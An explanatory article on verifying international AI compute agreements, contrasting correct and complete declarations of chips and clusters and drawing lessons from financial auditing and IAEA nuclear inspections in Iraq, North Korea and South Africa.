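# Correct and Complete Declarations: Verifying What States Report, and Fail to Report, About AI Compute

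## What is the difference between a correct declaration and a complete one?

Verifying an international agreement means that one party checks whether another is following the rules. The check usually starts from a declaration, a party's own report of the items or activities that the agreement requires it to disclose. A declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if it includes everything the party had to report. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) took these two tests from the nuclear inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They apply them to possible agreements on artificial intelligence, under which the owners and users of large amounts of AI hardware would have to declare what they own and how they use it.

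Suppose a state signs such an agreement and declares ten data centers, which together hold 100,000 AI chips (processors specialized for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100). Inspectors visit all ten sites, count the chips, and find that every count matches the declaration. But the state also owns an eleventh data center, with 10,000 chips, that it did not declare.

Everything the state reported is true, so its declaration is correct, and the inspectors who confirmed it did their job well. But the declaration is incomplete because it omits one site and one eleventh of the state's chips. The inspectors' notes contain no evidence about whether the state left anything out.

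Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security. The prover, which here is the state but could also be a company, must show that it complies. The verifier, which could be another government or an independent body, checks whether it does.

### The four combinations

A declaration can pass or fail each test separately. The same state, with its eleven sites and 110,000 chips, could have submitted any of these:

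| | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | All eleven sites, each described accurately | Ten sites described accurately; the eleventh missing |
| **Incorrect** | All eleven sites, but the state reports that site four runs weather forecasts when in fact it trains AI models | Ten sites, with 110,000 chips reported where there are 100,000; the eleventh missing |

The complete but incorrect declaration is easy to overlook, because people tend to picture cheating as concealment. Here the state has concealed no building and no chip. The verifier knows about site four, can go there, and has only to discover that the description is false. (It need not be a lie. A clerk who types the wrong chip model produces the same kind of fault.)

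A state might overstate its holdings at declared sites, as in the bottom right corner, to hide chips it keeps elsewhere. Suppose the verifier knows from sales records that the state bought 110,000 chips, but the ten declared sites hold only 100,000. The state can account for the other 10,000 by spreading them, on paper, over those ten sites. Inspectors who count carefully will then find 10,000 fewer chips than declared, which will reveal the omission. Checking correctness can therefore help with completeness, but only when the state has also lied about the listed sites. It would not help in the original example, where the state told the truth about all ten.

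Some faults could count as either a false entry or an omission, depending on the unit of the declaration. If site four holds 12,000 chips and the state reports 8,000, a declaration that lists sites has a wrong entry for site four, while one that lists individual chips, as a chip registry would, is missing 4,000 entries. This distinction matters less to an inspector than where the extra chips are, and here they are in a building whose address the verifier already has.

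A declaration can be correct and complete even if the state has broken the agreement, for example when it reports a training run that the agreement forbids. Baker and colleagues call this case "honest but non-compliant". Catching it requires a further check of whether the agreement allows what the state has declared.

### What there is to declare

A declaration is complete when it includes everything the agreement requires the state to declare. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines undeclared nuclear material as material that a state was required to declare and did not. By the same logic, a state that doesn't report a university's rack of fifty chips has omitted nothing if the agreement doesn't cover racks of that size.

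Agreements on AI would rest on computing power, or compute, because training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of it and because the chips that supply it are physical objects that inspectors can count and few firms can make. One company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists. Baker and colleagues point out that the alternatives are less suitable because electricity has many other uses, while data and algorithms take up very little space.

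A cluster is a set of AI chips networked to work together, and a data center is a facility that houses one or more clusters. A state could list every building it owns and still make an incomplete declaration by leaving out a cluster inside one of them. Baker and colleagues also extend the term "cluster" to chips in many places if a single entity controls them. If the term covered only chips in one place, the owner of the eleventh site could divide its 10,000 chips among twenty halls of 500 and claim to have no large cluster.

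Chips differ in speed, so a bare count can mislead. Analysts convert mixed hardware into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. In an example from Baker and colleagues, 100 high-end gaming processors have the computing power of 33 H100s. If the 10,000 chips at the eleventh site were gaming processors of that kind, they would equal 3,300 H100s. The conversion rate depends on the type of arithmetic compared (Baker and colleagues use 8-bit whole numbers at the theoretical maximum speed), so an agreement would have to set the rate in advance.

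H100-equivalents measure how fast a cluster can work. The work itself comes in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, which is roughly

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second that each chip actually performs × seconds of running time.

A small cluster can make up for its size by running longer. In ten months, the 10,000 chips at the hidden site perform as many operations as 100,000 chips of the same type would in one month, if both groups are kept equally busy.

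A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which an agreement forbids an activity or requires a party to declare it or submit it to monitoring. Drafters can set it in FLOP for a training run or in chips for a cluster. Baker and colleagues call a cluster large-scale if it has the power of thousands of high-end AI chips, and a use of compute large-scale if it matches what thousands of such chips can do over several months. They deliberately leave the threshold inexact, partly because a slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time, so no particular number is a natural boundary. They argue against a very low threshold because a rule that covered tens of AI chips would require the verifier to make sure that nobody had secretly assembled a hundred gaming processors.

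Whether a declaration is complete depends partly on the agreement's size threshold. Suppose a state declares ten sites and omits an eleventh that holds 10,000 H100s. If the agreement covers clusters of 5,000 H100s or more, the declaration is incomplete. If the threshold is 15,000, the same declaration may be complete, provided the state controls no other chips that would count toward the same cluster.

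### Why completeness is harder to prove

Put side by side, the two claims look alike:

- Correctness: for every site on the list, the entry is true.
- Completeness: for every site not on the list, the agreement did not require the state to list it.

A declaration is correct if it describes every listed site accurately, and complete if no unlisted site should have been on the list. A single counterexample refutes either claim. If a state lists ten sites, inspectors have ten addresses to check for correctness. Completeness is harder to check because an omitted site could be anywhere else, and nobody has told the inspectors where to look.

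Suppose a declaration lists ten sites, one entry is false, and any visit to that site would expose it. Inspectors who visit three sites at random have a 30 percent chance of finding the false entry, and they are certain to find it if they visit all ten. Now suppose instead that all ten entries are true but there is an eleventh site that was not declared. The declaration is correct but incomplete, and inspectors have no chance of finding the missing site by visiting the other ten. More inspectors, better instruments and surprise visits do not help, because they only improve the search of the declared sites.

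If the verifier initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the state has a hidden site, ten clean inspections of declared sites should not change that estimate. The inspections are equally likely to be clean whether or not there is a hidden site, provided that the state described the ten declared sites truthfully.

When a state reports ten sites accurately, that is some evidence that it hasn't carelessly left others out, since accurate reporting may be a habit. It is weak evidence at best that the state isn't hiding a site on purpose, because a state that is hiding one has an unusually good reason to keep its declared sites in perfect order.

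A better objection is that inspectors at a declared site may find leads to an undeclared one. They might see a maintenance contract for 110,000 chips when the declaration lists 100,000, or find names on the payroll of engineers who never seem to be in the building. This is true and important, but the contract is useful because it covers chips beyond those on the list, which recounting the listed chips would not have revealed.

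The asymmetry is awkward for honest states too. A state can show that its declaration is correct by opening its ten declared sites. But if it has no eleventh site, it has nothing to open that would prove this. The most it can do is make a search easy, by giving access to records, people and places that the verifier chooses. Even then, the search gives the verifier a degree of confidence, not proof. The IAEA, after decades of practice, concedes that absolute assurance is impossible and aims for "credible assurances".

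Baker and colleagues observe that a rational prover with something to hide will choose the route least likely to be detected. So if the chance of catching a false entry is already 95 percent and the chance of finding a hidden site is 20 percent, raising the first figure to 99 percent does almost nothing to deter a state that can build a hidden site.

### How financial auditors handle the same problem

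Accountants deal with this problem every year. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Under its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, managers who present a set of accounts make several separate claims. One, "existence or occurrence", is that the assets are real and the recorded transactions took place. Another, "completeness", is that the accounts include everything they should.

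Auditors test the two claims in opposite directions. To test whether recorded sales occurred, as ACCA's *The audit of assertions* explains, the auditor starts from entries in the ledger and works back to the invoices, dispatch notes and orders behind them. To test whether the ledger is complete, the auditor starts from the orders and works forward to the ledger, looking for any that never arrived. (ACCA is the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a professional body, and the article is for its examination candidates.)

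One of the practice questions, which could almost be about data centers, is which procedure gives evidence that a company's register of fixed assets is complete. An auditor can test completeness by choosing machines on the factory floor and looking them up in the register. Choosing assets from the register and going to the premises to see them is a tempting answer, but it shows only that the listed assets exist. The inspectors in the invented example followed this second procedure ten times.

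Even the factory-floor test works only on floors the auditor can reach, so it misses a machine in a warehouse that nobody has mentioned. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, addresses this problem. It states that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and must instead sample from a source in which the omitted items would appear. To look for debts that a company has left out, the auditor can check the payments it made after the accounts closed, since a company generally has to pay its suppliers whether or not it recorded the bill. To look for unrecorded sales, the auditor can start from shipping documents.

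Some auditors still check correctness when they should be checking completeness. ACCA, which monitors auditors' work, describes one who checked recorded creditors against their invoices instead of looking for creditors that the client had not recorded. For bank balances, ACCA suggests that the auditor watch the client log in to online banking, in case an unfamiliar account appears.

The IAEA Bulletin (1999) compared a state's report of its nuclear inventory to a company's financial statements, and the comparison carries over fairly well to AI. A state under a compute limit resembles a company that wants to hide debts, so the main error to look for is understatement. Verifiers can look for it by checking the declaration against records that were kept for another purpose and in which a hidden cluster would leave a trace. Records of chip sales and electricity supply are two candidates.

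The comparison with financial auditing is weaker when it comes to who keeps the records. The PCAOB tells auditors to put more trust in evidence from a knowledgeable source that is independent of the company. An ordinary company has little power over its bank's records, but a government may have considerable power over those of its electricity suppliers and chip importers. It can also decide which warehouses a foreign inspector may enter.

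## How did nuclear inspectors learn to check for what was not declared?

The IAEA uses nuclear safeguards to check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Until 1991 its inspectors concentrated on whether declarations were correct. They began checking whether declarations were also complete after Iraq was found to have a hidden weapons program, and they worked out how to do this in two difficult cases at the same time, North Korea and South Africa.

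### Safeguards before 1991

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, requires each member without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA can inspect all of the member's nuclear material. These agreements follow a 1972 model, usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

The state begins by filing an initial report, which lists its nuclear material and describes its facilities. Inspectors visit the facilities, measure the material and compare it with the report. From then on they keep accounts for each facility, much as a shop does when it takes stock:

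material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because no measurement is exact, but a large remainder needs an explanation. Inspectors close each account once a year. Between visits, seals and cameras help them tell whether anyone has moved the material.

This is a good way to notice that declared material has gone missing, but it reveals very little about material that never entered the accounts. The drafters of the model agreement foresaw this problem. They applied safeguards to "all" nuclear material and rejected a proposal to confine inspection to what a state reported. Some governments have since disputed how much authority this gives the inspectors. In practice, though, inspectors looked at what states had declared. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995) attributes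 this to "practical, rather than legal, considerations".

On routine inspections, inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" inside a declared facility. According to the IAEA Bulletin, this left them little ability to detect an activity that used none of the declared material.

Habit probably mattered too. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes the first safeguards system, from 1961, as built around particular facilities and items. It was meant to ensure that countries did not misuse reactors or fuel they had received from abroad. Suppliers knew what they had shipped, so inspectors had little need to check whether a declaration was complete. Under the NPT, inspectors had to cover everything a country owned, including what it had made itself, but they kept working facility by facility.

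Richard Hooper, who managed the later reform of safeguards, wrote in an article for the IAEA (2003) that inspectors proceeded on the "tacit assumption" that a state's initial report was complete. Nobody systematically looked for secret plants, but the inspection schedule allowed for them. Inspectors set the time between visits by how long a state would need to turn a given material into a usable weapon component, because the state might already have a secret plant ready to do the conversion. Plutonium in spent reactor fuel, for example, had to be checked every three months.

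Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that it had also been running a large secret program to build nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, reports that part of the program was close to the research that the IAEA was inspecting. In July 1991 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees its work, condemned Iraq for failing to declare material and activities. That December Hans Blix, then the agency's Director General, told the Board that inspectors could not search a whole country for something a state had concealed without information about where to look.

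### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. North Korea then filed its initial report, and inspectors had to decide whether to believe it.

The main question was about plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor. To use it in a weapon, a state must first dissolve the spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically. North Korea had declared how much separation it had done, and inspectors took samples to see whether the physical evidence agreed.

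Inspectors can check a state's declared history against samples because chemists can date when plutonium was separated. Reactor plutonium includes some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the existing americium, so the amount present later indicates how long ago the separation took place. If a state says that it separated plutonium once and the samples give several dates, the declaration is wrong. Inspectors can also check the waste. The plutonium left in the waste from one batch of fuel should have the same mix of isotopes as the plutonium extracted from that batch, so a mismatch means there was another batch.

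In North Korea, the analysis did not fit the declaration. Inspectors could tell that the declared history was wrong or incomplete, but not whether North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted or, if so, how much. They wanted to sample more waste to help find out, and satellite images from a member state had shown two undeclared sites that appeared to hold some. The IAEA did not claim that either site held hidden plutonium.

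The sites lay outside routine access, so Blix requested a special inspection, which can reach places a state has never declared. On 25 February 1993 the Board decided that access was "essential and urgent". North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board adopted a resolution stating that there had still been "no positive response" by the end of March and finding North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General on the Implementation of the Resolution* (1993) reproduces the text. The Board also referred the matter to the UN Security Council, as the Arms Control Association's *Comments and Background on IAEA Action on North Korea* (1993) reported the same day.

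The inspectors had shown from physical evidence that North Korea's account of its own past was unreliable, which no one had managed to do with Iraq before the war. But they could not establish what had happened. Hooper wrote in 2003 that many inconsistencies remained unresolved and that the IAEA still could not draw any conclusion about the completeness of the country's initial report.

### South Africa, 1991–93

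South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, and its safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September. That month the IAEA's General Conference, where all its member states meet, asked the Director General to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. The country had been enriching uranium for years in plants without international inspection, and many people suspected it had built bombs.

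In March 1993, South Africa's president admitted that the country had built nuclear weapons. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) gives the history. South Africa completed its first nuclear device in 1979 and had six by the end of 1989, with a seventh unfinished. In February 1990 the president ordered them destroyed. Technicians melted down the uranium. The weapons maker had returned the last of it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state's civilian nuclear body, by 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. South Africa's initial report, filed on 30 October, therefore listed the uranium but not the weapons that had contained it.

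The inspectors did not yet know this, so they had to find out how much highly enriched uranium South Africa had ever made and whether it had declared all of it. They made use of the fact that uranium, unlike buildings or documents, is subject to a conservation law.

#### Balancing the uranium

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that makes reactors and bombs work. An enrichment plant divides it into a small amount of product that is richer in uranium-235 and a large amount of depleted uranium that is poorer in it. (Uranium counts as highly enriched if it is at least 20 percent uranium-235.) Since the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235,

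uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses.

Suppose a plant has taken in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 711 kilograms of uranium-235. The operator declares enriched uranium that contains 270 kilograms, and inspectors find another 411 kilograms in the drums of depleted uranium. That leaves 30 kilograms unaccounted for. Losses or poor measurements may explain the difference, or the plant may have produced enriched uranium that the operator has not declared.

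The IAEA's team calculated such balances for two plants at Pelindaba, the AEC's main site. The Pilot Enrichment Plant made highly enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989, though technical problems interrupted production for almost two years. The Semi-Commercial Enrichment Plant made low enriched uranium for power station fuel.

IAEA inspectors depended on old records to check South Africa's nuclear declaration. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) first offered the pilot plant's operating records. When the inspectors said these were not enough, South Africa added the accounting records of both plants, the history of its uranium imports, electricity readings from 1980 onward and the AEC's own past calculations of missing material. The safeguards agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years,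 but many went back to the mid-1970s and "fortunately, had not been destroyed". The inspectors checked a random selection for consistency and examined in detail the periods when production had risen or fallen.

A state with years to prepare might forge such records. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recorded conversations from an American government laboratory, former inspectors recall how they checked for forgery in South Africa. The country would not let the records leave but allowed the inspectors to take a few samples. Agencies from several countries, including the FBI, dated the paper and ink, and all arrived at the right dates. One inspector, who rebuilt 15 years of operations with a hand calculator, says he never doubted the records anyway. After a while he recognized the habits of individual clerks, and he didn't think anyone could fake those.

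The team also compared the amounts of uranium recorded as going from the plants to the conversion and fuel factories with the stock in the initial report, and these agreed. It then checked whether operators had fed imported uranium into the pilot plant. South Africa had bought low enriched uranium from abroad in 1981, and using it in place of natural uranium would have let the plant make more highly enriched uranium with the same effort. Any estimate based on natural feed would then have been too low. The team analyzed samples and found no sign that this had happened.

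#### The balance that did not close

In September 1992 the IAEA reported finding no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but it also reported "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium-235 balances of both plants.

The problem at the pilot plant probably came from the depleted uranium. A material balance requires measurements of both the product and the depleted uranium. The plant's managers had measured the valuable product carefully but had no formal program for measuring the depleted uranium, which was worth little to them. Inspectors could not easily make up for this by measuring the waste afterward. One inspector recalls in the PNNL conversations that the waste stood in thousands of drums on a hill where there were cobras, and that a properly random sample might require the last drum in the last row.

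The team made four more visits over the following year and tried a second method. It estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, instead of tracing where the uranium-235 had gone. A plant's output depends on how many of its stages are working, how well they work and for how long. So the team went through many thousands of records of operation and shutdown, and technical reports on problems peculiar to the plant, such as chemical losses in its process gas.

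The two methods can fail for different reasons, so it is worth using both even though neither is very precise. Poor measurements of the depleted uranium make the balance inaccurate but affect an estimate of capacity much less. False operating records could distort the capacity estimate, but a forger would have to keep the logs of each stage, the electricity readings, and the feed and product registers consistent for more than a decade.

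In September 1993 the IAEA reported that the discrepancy at the pilot plant had shrunk substantially and that it was now "reasonable to conclude" that the balance was consistent. It also concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made was consistent with the amount declared. Neither report gave a total. An inspector later spoke of some hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium.

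#### What the inspectors missed

On 24 March 1993, before the second report, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and given them up. Members of the IAEA's team happened to be at the AEC that day, still checking whether the inventory was complete.

The admission allows an unusual comparison between what inspectors found and what had really been there, with mixed results. In 1992 the team asked to visit Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. It saw a metal building with a concrete floor, took environmental samples, and found no evidence of past or current nuclear testing. South Africa had never carried out a nuclear test there, but it had dug two shafts for that purpose in the 1970s. The IAEA's account of the 1992 visit does not mention the shafts. The following year, inspectors watched workers fill them with sand and concrete.

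The AEC also told the team in 1992 about a site near Mosselbay where it had once planned a research reactor. Nobody had built anything there, so the team did not visit. In 1993 the team learned that the reactor had been part of the weapons program's plans and might have produced plutonium and tritium if built. The sites listed in the 1992 report also did not include the weapons factory, a complex called the Circle about 15 kilometers from Pelindaba, where workers had assembled and stored the bombs.

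The declaration may still have been complete. South Africa had removed the uranium from the Circle and decontaminated the facility before the agreement took effect, and the agreement covered present material and facilities, not past weapons work. But the episode shows that the team was much better placed to judge the stock of uranium than the list of sites. It could check the stock with a physical calculation, while for the sites it had to rely on the visits it had thought to request and the absence of any tip about others. Even a perfect uranium balance at two known enrichment plants would not have revealed a third plant with its own supply of uranium.

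South Africa's stock of highly enriched uranium did hint at its weapons. According to one inspector in the PNNL conversations, the country had far more than it needed to fuel its research reactor, and the IAEA would have had to raise the excess if the government had not explained it.

Some uncertainty remained after 1993:

- The discrepancy at the Semi-Commercial Enrichment Plant was still open. The team had given it lower priority because that plant was designed to make only low enriched uranium.
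- South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it supplied to the weapons program, which it had treated as ordinary metal.
- The AEC wanted to protect its foreign suppliers, so the team never saw the shipping documents for some of the imported uranium.
- Officials had destroyed most of the classified weapons documents by 23 March 1993, the day before the announcement. The team reconstructed the program from what was left, such as the logbooks for individual weapons, and from interviews.

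Because the surviving records could have helped someone build another bomb, the team then recommended destroying them too, after a three-month wait for any last questions. That was sensible, but it makes this part of the check hard to repeat.

The IAEA took until its statement for 2010 to include South Africa among the countries where it had found no sign of undeclared material or activities, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

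### Why the South African test got further

In both countries, inspectors could check past production physically, because plutonium and uranium leave traces in waste and a given plant can produce only so much. These checks were enough to expose a problem in North Korea, but to resolve one, inspectors also needed the operator's records and the freedom to follow up whatever looked wrong.

South Africa went beyond its obligations in providing both records and access. It handed over records that it could lawfully have thrown away. It also promised inspectors access "anytime, anyplace", and the IAEA confirms that the team was able to visit every location it asked to see. In his account for the IAEA, Hooper treats such cooperation as close to a requirement, because checking the completeness of an initial report may take access to people and places that a state has no legal duty to provide. He notes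 that North Korea cooperated well at first, but that its cooperation "eroded quickly" as problems surfaced.

This makes the South African result less reassuring. By 1991 the government had dismantled its weapons and returned the uranium to civilian stores. It wanted the world to believe this, and it apparently had no uranium to hide. A state that had kept back a few bombs' worth would have been less eager to open its logbooks. The case shows that a willing state can go a long way toward proving that its declaration is complete, but not that the same methods would uncover a hidden stock in a state that resists.

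It is still useful for honest states to have a way to clear themselves. Once one country has opened 15 years of records and every site on the inspectors' list, it's harder for another to insist that access to two waste sites is too much to ask. A state may have unrelated military secrets to protect, so a refusal doesn't prove cheating. But it leaves the discrepancy unresolved, and the IAEA's Board considered North Korea's refusal serious enough to report to the Security Council.

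The inspectors were also somewhat lucky that South Africa had kept its older records. If it had followed the five-year rule and destroyed them, the inspectors would have had no logs for most of the years when the pilot plant made highly enriched uranium. One inspector says the assessment was possible only because the records had survived.

### Completeness becomes part of the job

The phrase "correctness and completeness" dates from these years. A participant in the PNNL conversations recalls a long discussion in Blix's offices about whether correctness already implied completeness. Those present decided it did not.

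The Board turned the idea into policy in stages:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| February 1992 | The Board reaffirms that safeguards must provide assurance that declarations are both correct and complete |
| February 1993 | It applies this to North Korea, and calls for access to the two sites |
| June 1993 | It asks the Director General for concrete proposals to strengthen safeguards |
| March 1995 | It endorses the general direction of the resulting plan, and repeats that safeguards should be designed to verify both correctness and completeness |
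| June 1995 | It takes note of his plan to introduce the measures that existing agreements already allow |

The plan was called Programme 93+2 because it began in 1993 and the staff had two years to produce proposals. The IAEA divided the proposals into two parts. Inspectors could start at once on the first part, which included taking environmental samples at places they already had the right to enter. Tiny traces of uranium or plutonium in such samples can reveal undeclared work. The second part needed new legal authority, which came in May 1997 when the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that states can add to their safeguards agreements.

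A state that accepts the protocol must expand its declaration to cover the whole chain from uranium mines to nuclear waste, as well as related research and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can also visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take environmental samples beyond the declared locations. A secret enrichment plant has to get uranium, special equipment and trained people from somewhere, and most of these tools create more ways for evidence of such a program to contradict what is on record.

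To use this information, the IAEA also had to change how it reached its conclusions. Inspectors can judge correctness one facility at a time, but they have no file to check for a facility that was never declared. Analysts therefore began to evaluate each state as a whole. According to Hooper, writing for the IAEA, they check whether the parts of a declared program fit together, whether the state's equipment imports make sense for that program, and whether material production and stocks match the use that the program implies. They also examine every plausible route by which the state could obtain material for a weapon. Their sources include inspection results, satellite images, trade journals and tips from other governments.

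Inspectors have to keep checking for undeclared activity for as long as the agreement lasts. The reconstruction in South Africa established a starting point, but a state whose first declaration was complete can build something in secret five years later. Inspectors also have hardly anything to count in many countries. In March 2003, about 120 states had, or were expected to have, a simplified arrangement because they reported little or no nuclear material. Hooper remarks that for these states, correctness and completeness are the same, because a report of nothing is accurate only if there is nothing to report.

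In return for the extra openness, inspectors could check some declared material less often in states where they could be more confident that there was no secret plant to convert stolen material. The interval between checks for plutonium in spent fuel went from three months to a year.

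## What do correctness and completeness mean for AI compute?

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) applied the lesson of Iraq to AI. He compared the track records of three kinds of nuclear agreement and found that comprehensive safeguards had worked better at declared facilities than at detecting secret ones. As far as the public knows, no state has tried to remove a bomb's worth of nuclear material from a facility under these safeguards. Yet Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under them, and the IAEA did not notice. Inspectors watched the declared sites well, which gave a state that wanted to cheat a good reason to cheat elsewhere.

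Baker also examined why the negotiators left this gap. The publications he cites suggest, mostly without evidence, that the negotiators trusted intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought few states could build a whole fuel cycle alone, and saw no acceptable or effective way for inspectors to search. Closing the gap later required a new protocol that each state had to ratify, and many still have not. So he recommends that a first agreement on AI, even if incomplete, give verifiers powers that are easy to extend.

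Baker sketched a system in which states report the location and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip. The verifier then makes sure that few chips are at undeclared locations and that nobody has tampered with the declared ones. Tampering matters because he expected the chips to help record what they were used for. Two years later, the RAND paper on which he was lead author made the requirement that declarations be "correct and complete" the starting point for a more general scheme.

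### The four subgoals

Baker and colleagues envisage two kinds of declaration, one in which an owner lists its large clusters and another in which it reports how it used them. The second is far more sensitive because it includes training data, code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The verifier would therefore examine it with technology that reveals little beyond whether the owner has complied.

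They then divide the verifier's job into four subgoals. The violations below are invented, and the state is the one with ten declared sites.

| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| **1A** | The owner describes its declared uses accurately | The state reports that site two trained a model to read medical scans. In fact it trained a model to break into computer networks. |
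| **1B** | The declared uses comply with the rules | The state truthfully reports a training run at site five that took three times the FLOP the agreement allows. |
| **2A** | Declared clusters have no undeclared large-scale uses | Site seven has 12,000 chips. The state truthfully reports a job that ran on 6,000 of them for three months, and leaves out another job that ran on the rest. |
| **2B** | There are no undeclared large-scale clusters | Site nine has 6,000 extra chips behind a door marked "storage". Or the state runs an eleventh site that it never listed. |

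Subgoal 1A corresponds to the IAEA's test of correctness, and 2A and 2B together correspond to completeness. Baker and colleagues added 1B because a state can be open about doing something forbidden. Under 1A, the verifier may have to check claims about training, running finished models, and non-AI work, such as the weather forecasts supposedly produced at site four.

A verifier who succeeds at all four has ruled out every large-scale violation, because every large-scale use of AI chips falls under one of them. Any such use has to run on some cluster. If the owner has not declared the cluster, the use falls under 2B. If the owner has declared the cluster but not the use, it falls under 2A. If the owner has declared the use but described it falsely, it falls under 1A. If the owner has declared the use and described it truthfully, the verifier compares it with the rules under 1B.

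In practice the verifier will be less than certain about each subgoal, and therefore about the conclusion. A state could also exploit a loophole by combining small violations. Suppose the agreement covers uses of 5,000 chips or more. A state could secretly use 3,000 chips at a declared site and another 3,000 at a hidden one. Neither group reaches the threshold, but together they exceed it.

To provide a margin of safety, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could halve the threshold each time the overall goal splits in two. Two splits produce four subgoals, so a threshold of 5,000 chips would become 1,250 for each. This closes the loophole, but inspectors would have to look for hidden clusters a quarter of the size, which are harder to find.

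Some rules do not need all four. If an agreement only caps how much computing power each state may own, it doesn't matter what the chips are doing, and the verifier needs only declarations of ownership and 2B. A company might instead promise to serve its customers with a particular model and not a cheaper substitute. 1A is enough to verify that, because the company can show the work it did. Completeness is necessary when a party promises not to do something, or not to have more than a certain amount of something.

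### Undeclared work in a declared building

Suppose the state now declares its eleventh site. Inspectors visit all eleven, count 110,000 chips and find no others anywhere. The list of clusters is now complete, but the list of uses may not be, because the same chips that process customers' questions during the day could train a forbidden model at night.

For AI, completeness has two parts, and a state can satisfy one without the other. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because an operator can process undeclared uranium in a declared plant. But the operator has to bring the uranium in and take the product out, and inspectors can weigh both. A data center doing undeclared work takes in electricity and data, as it would for declared work, and its output is a file, so inspectors have no comparable material to weigh.

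The verifier does have one advantage under 2A, which is that a declared cluster can only do so much. If the 12,000 chips at site seven are available around the clock for 90 days, they provide

12,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 25.9 million chip-hours.

The state's reported job used half of the chips, or about 13 million chip-hours, which leaves another 13 million unexplained. This compute accounting resembles the uranium balance in South Africa, since in both cases inspectors can look for something missing because they know how much there was to begin with. Inspectors still need a way to measure what the chips did.

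A state that wanted to cheat could make the total add up by claiming that the reported job needed all 12,000 chips for the whole 90 days. No chip-hours would then be missing, but the description of the job would be false, and the verifier would have to catch that under 1A. Accounting for chip-hours is therefore only as reliable as the checks on what each declared job required.

Under 2B the verifier has no such total for each site, although chip production records might supply one for a whole country. The difficulty also depends on where the hidden cluster is. Baker and colleagues distinguish undeclared clusters inside known data centers from those that stand alone. Inspectors have the right address for the first kind and need to search a building, but they may need to search a whole country to find the second.

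Searching a building isn't trivial either. Baker's earlier review lists several ways an owner could hide chips in a declared data center: mixing them in with the declared chips, putting them in rooms that supposedly hold none, building a secret room, or moving them between rooms ahead of the inspectors. He proposes that inspectors count chips, check identifiers, compare the building with its floor plans and watch the exits while they work.

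### Escape, acquisition and hidden capacity

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the problem in another way. They start from the chips and where they are, with declarations in a supporting role. Their principle is that any group of chips large enough to violate the agreement must be under a "control regime", which in their preferred version means inside a facility that inspectors monitor. This leaves three problems, which they adapted from a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025):

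- **Preventing escape from the control regime.** This succeeds if no monitored facility violates the agreement. It covers roughly the same ground as 1A, 1B and 2A.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition.** This succeeds if all new chips above the threshold go into monitored facilities. It corresponds to 2B for chips that nobody has made yet.
- **Detecting hidden capacity.** This succeeds if the verifier finds all existing chips above the threshold and brings them under monitoring. It corresponds to 2B for chips that are already out there.

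The fit is imperfect. The definition of "escape" concerns a monitored facility that breaks the rules, although the word suggests someone removing chips from a facility. The categories can also overlap. The 6,000 chips behind the storage door at site nine could count as an escape, because inspectors monitor the building, or as hidden capacity, because they don't monitor those chips.

The three-part division is more useful for thinking about when the verifier needs to search. If every new chip goes straight from the factory to a monitored facility, the verifier needs to search for hidden clusters only when the agreement begins, to find chips made earlier. Baker and colleagues put old and new chips together under 2B, which makes this harder to see. But their scheme separates false reports from missing ones inside a declared facility, and the two need different checks.

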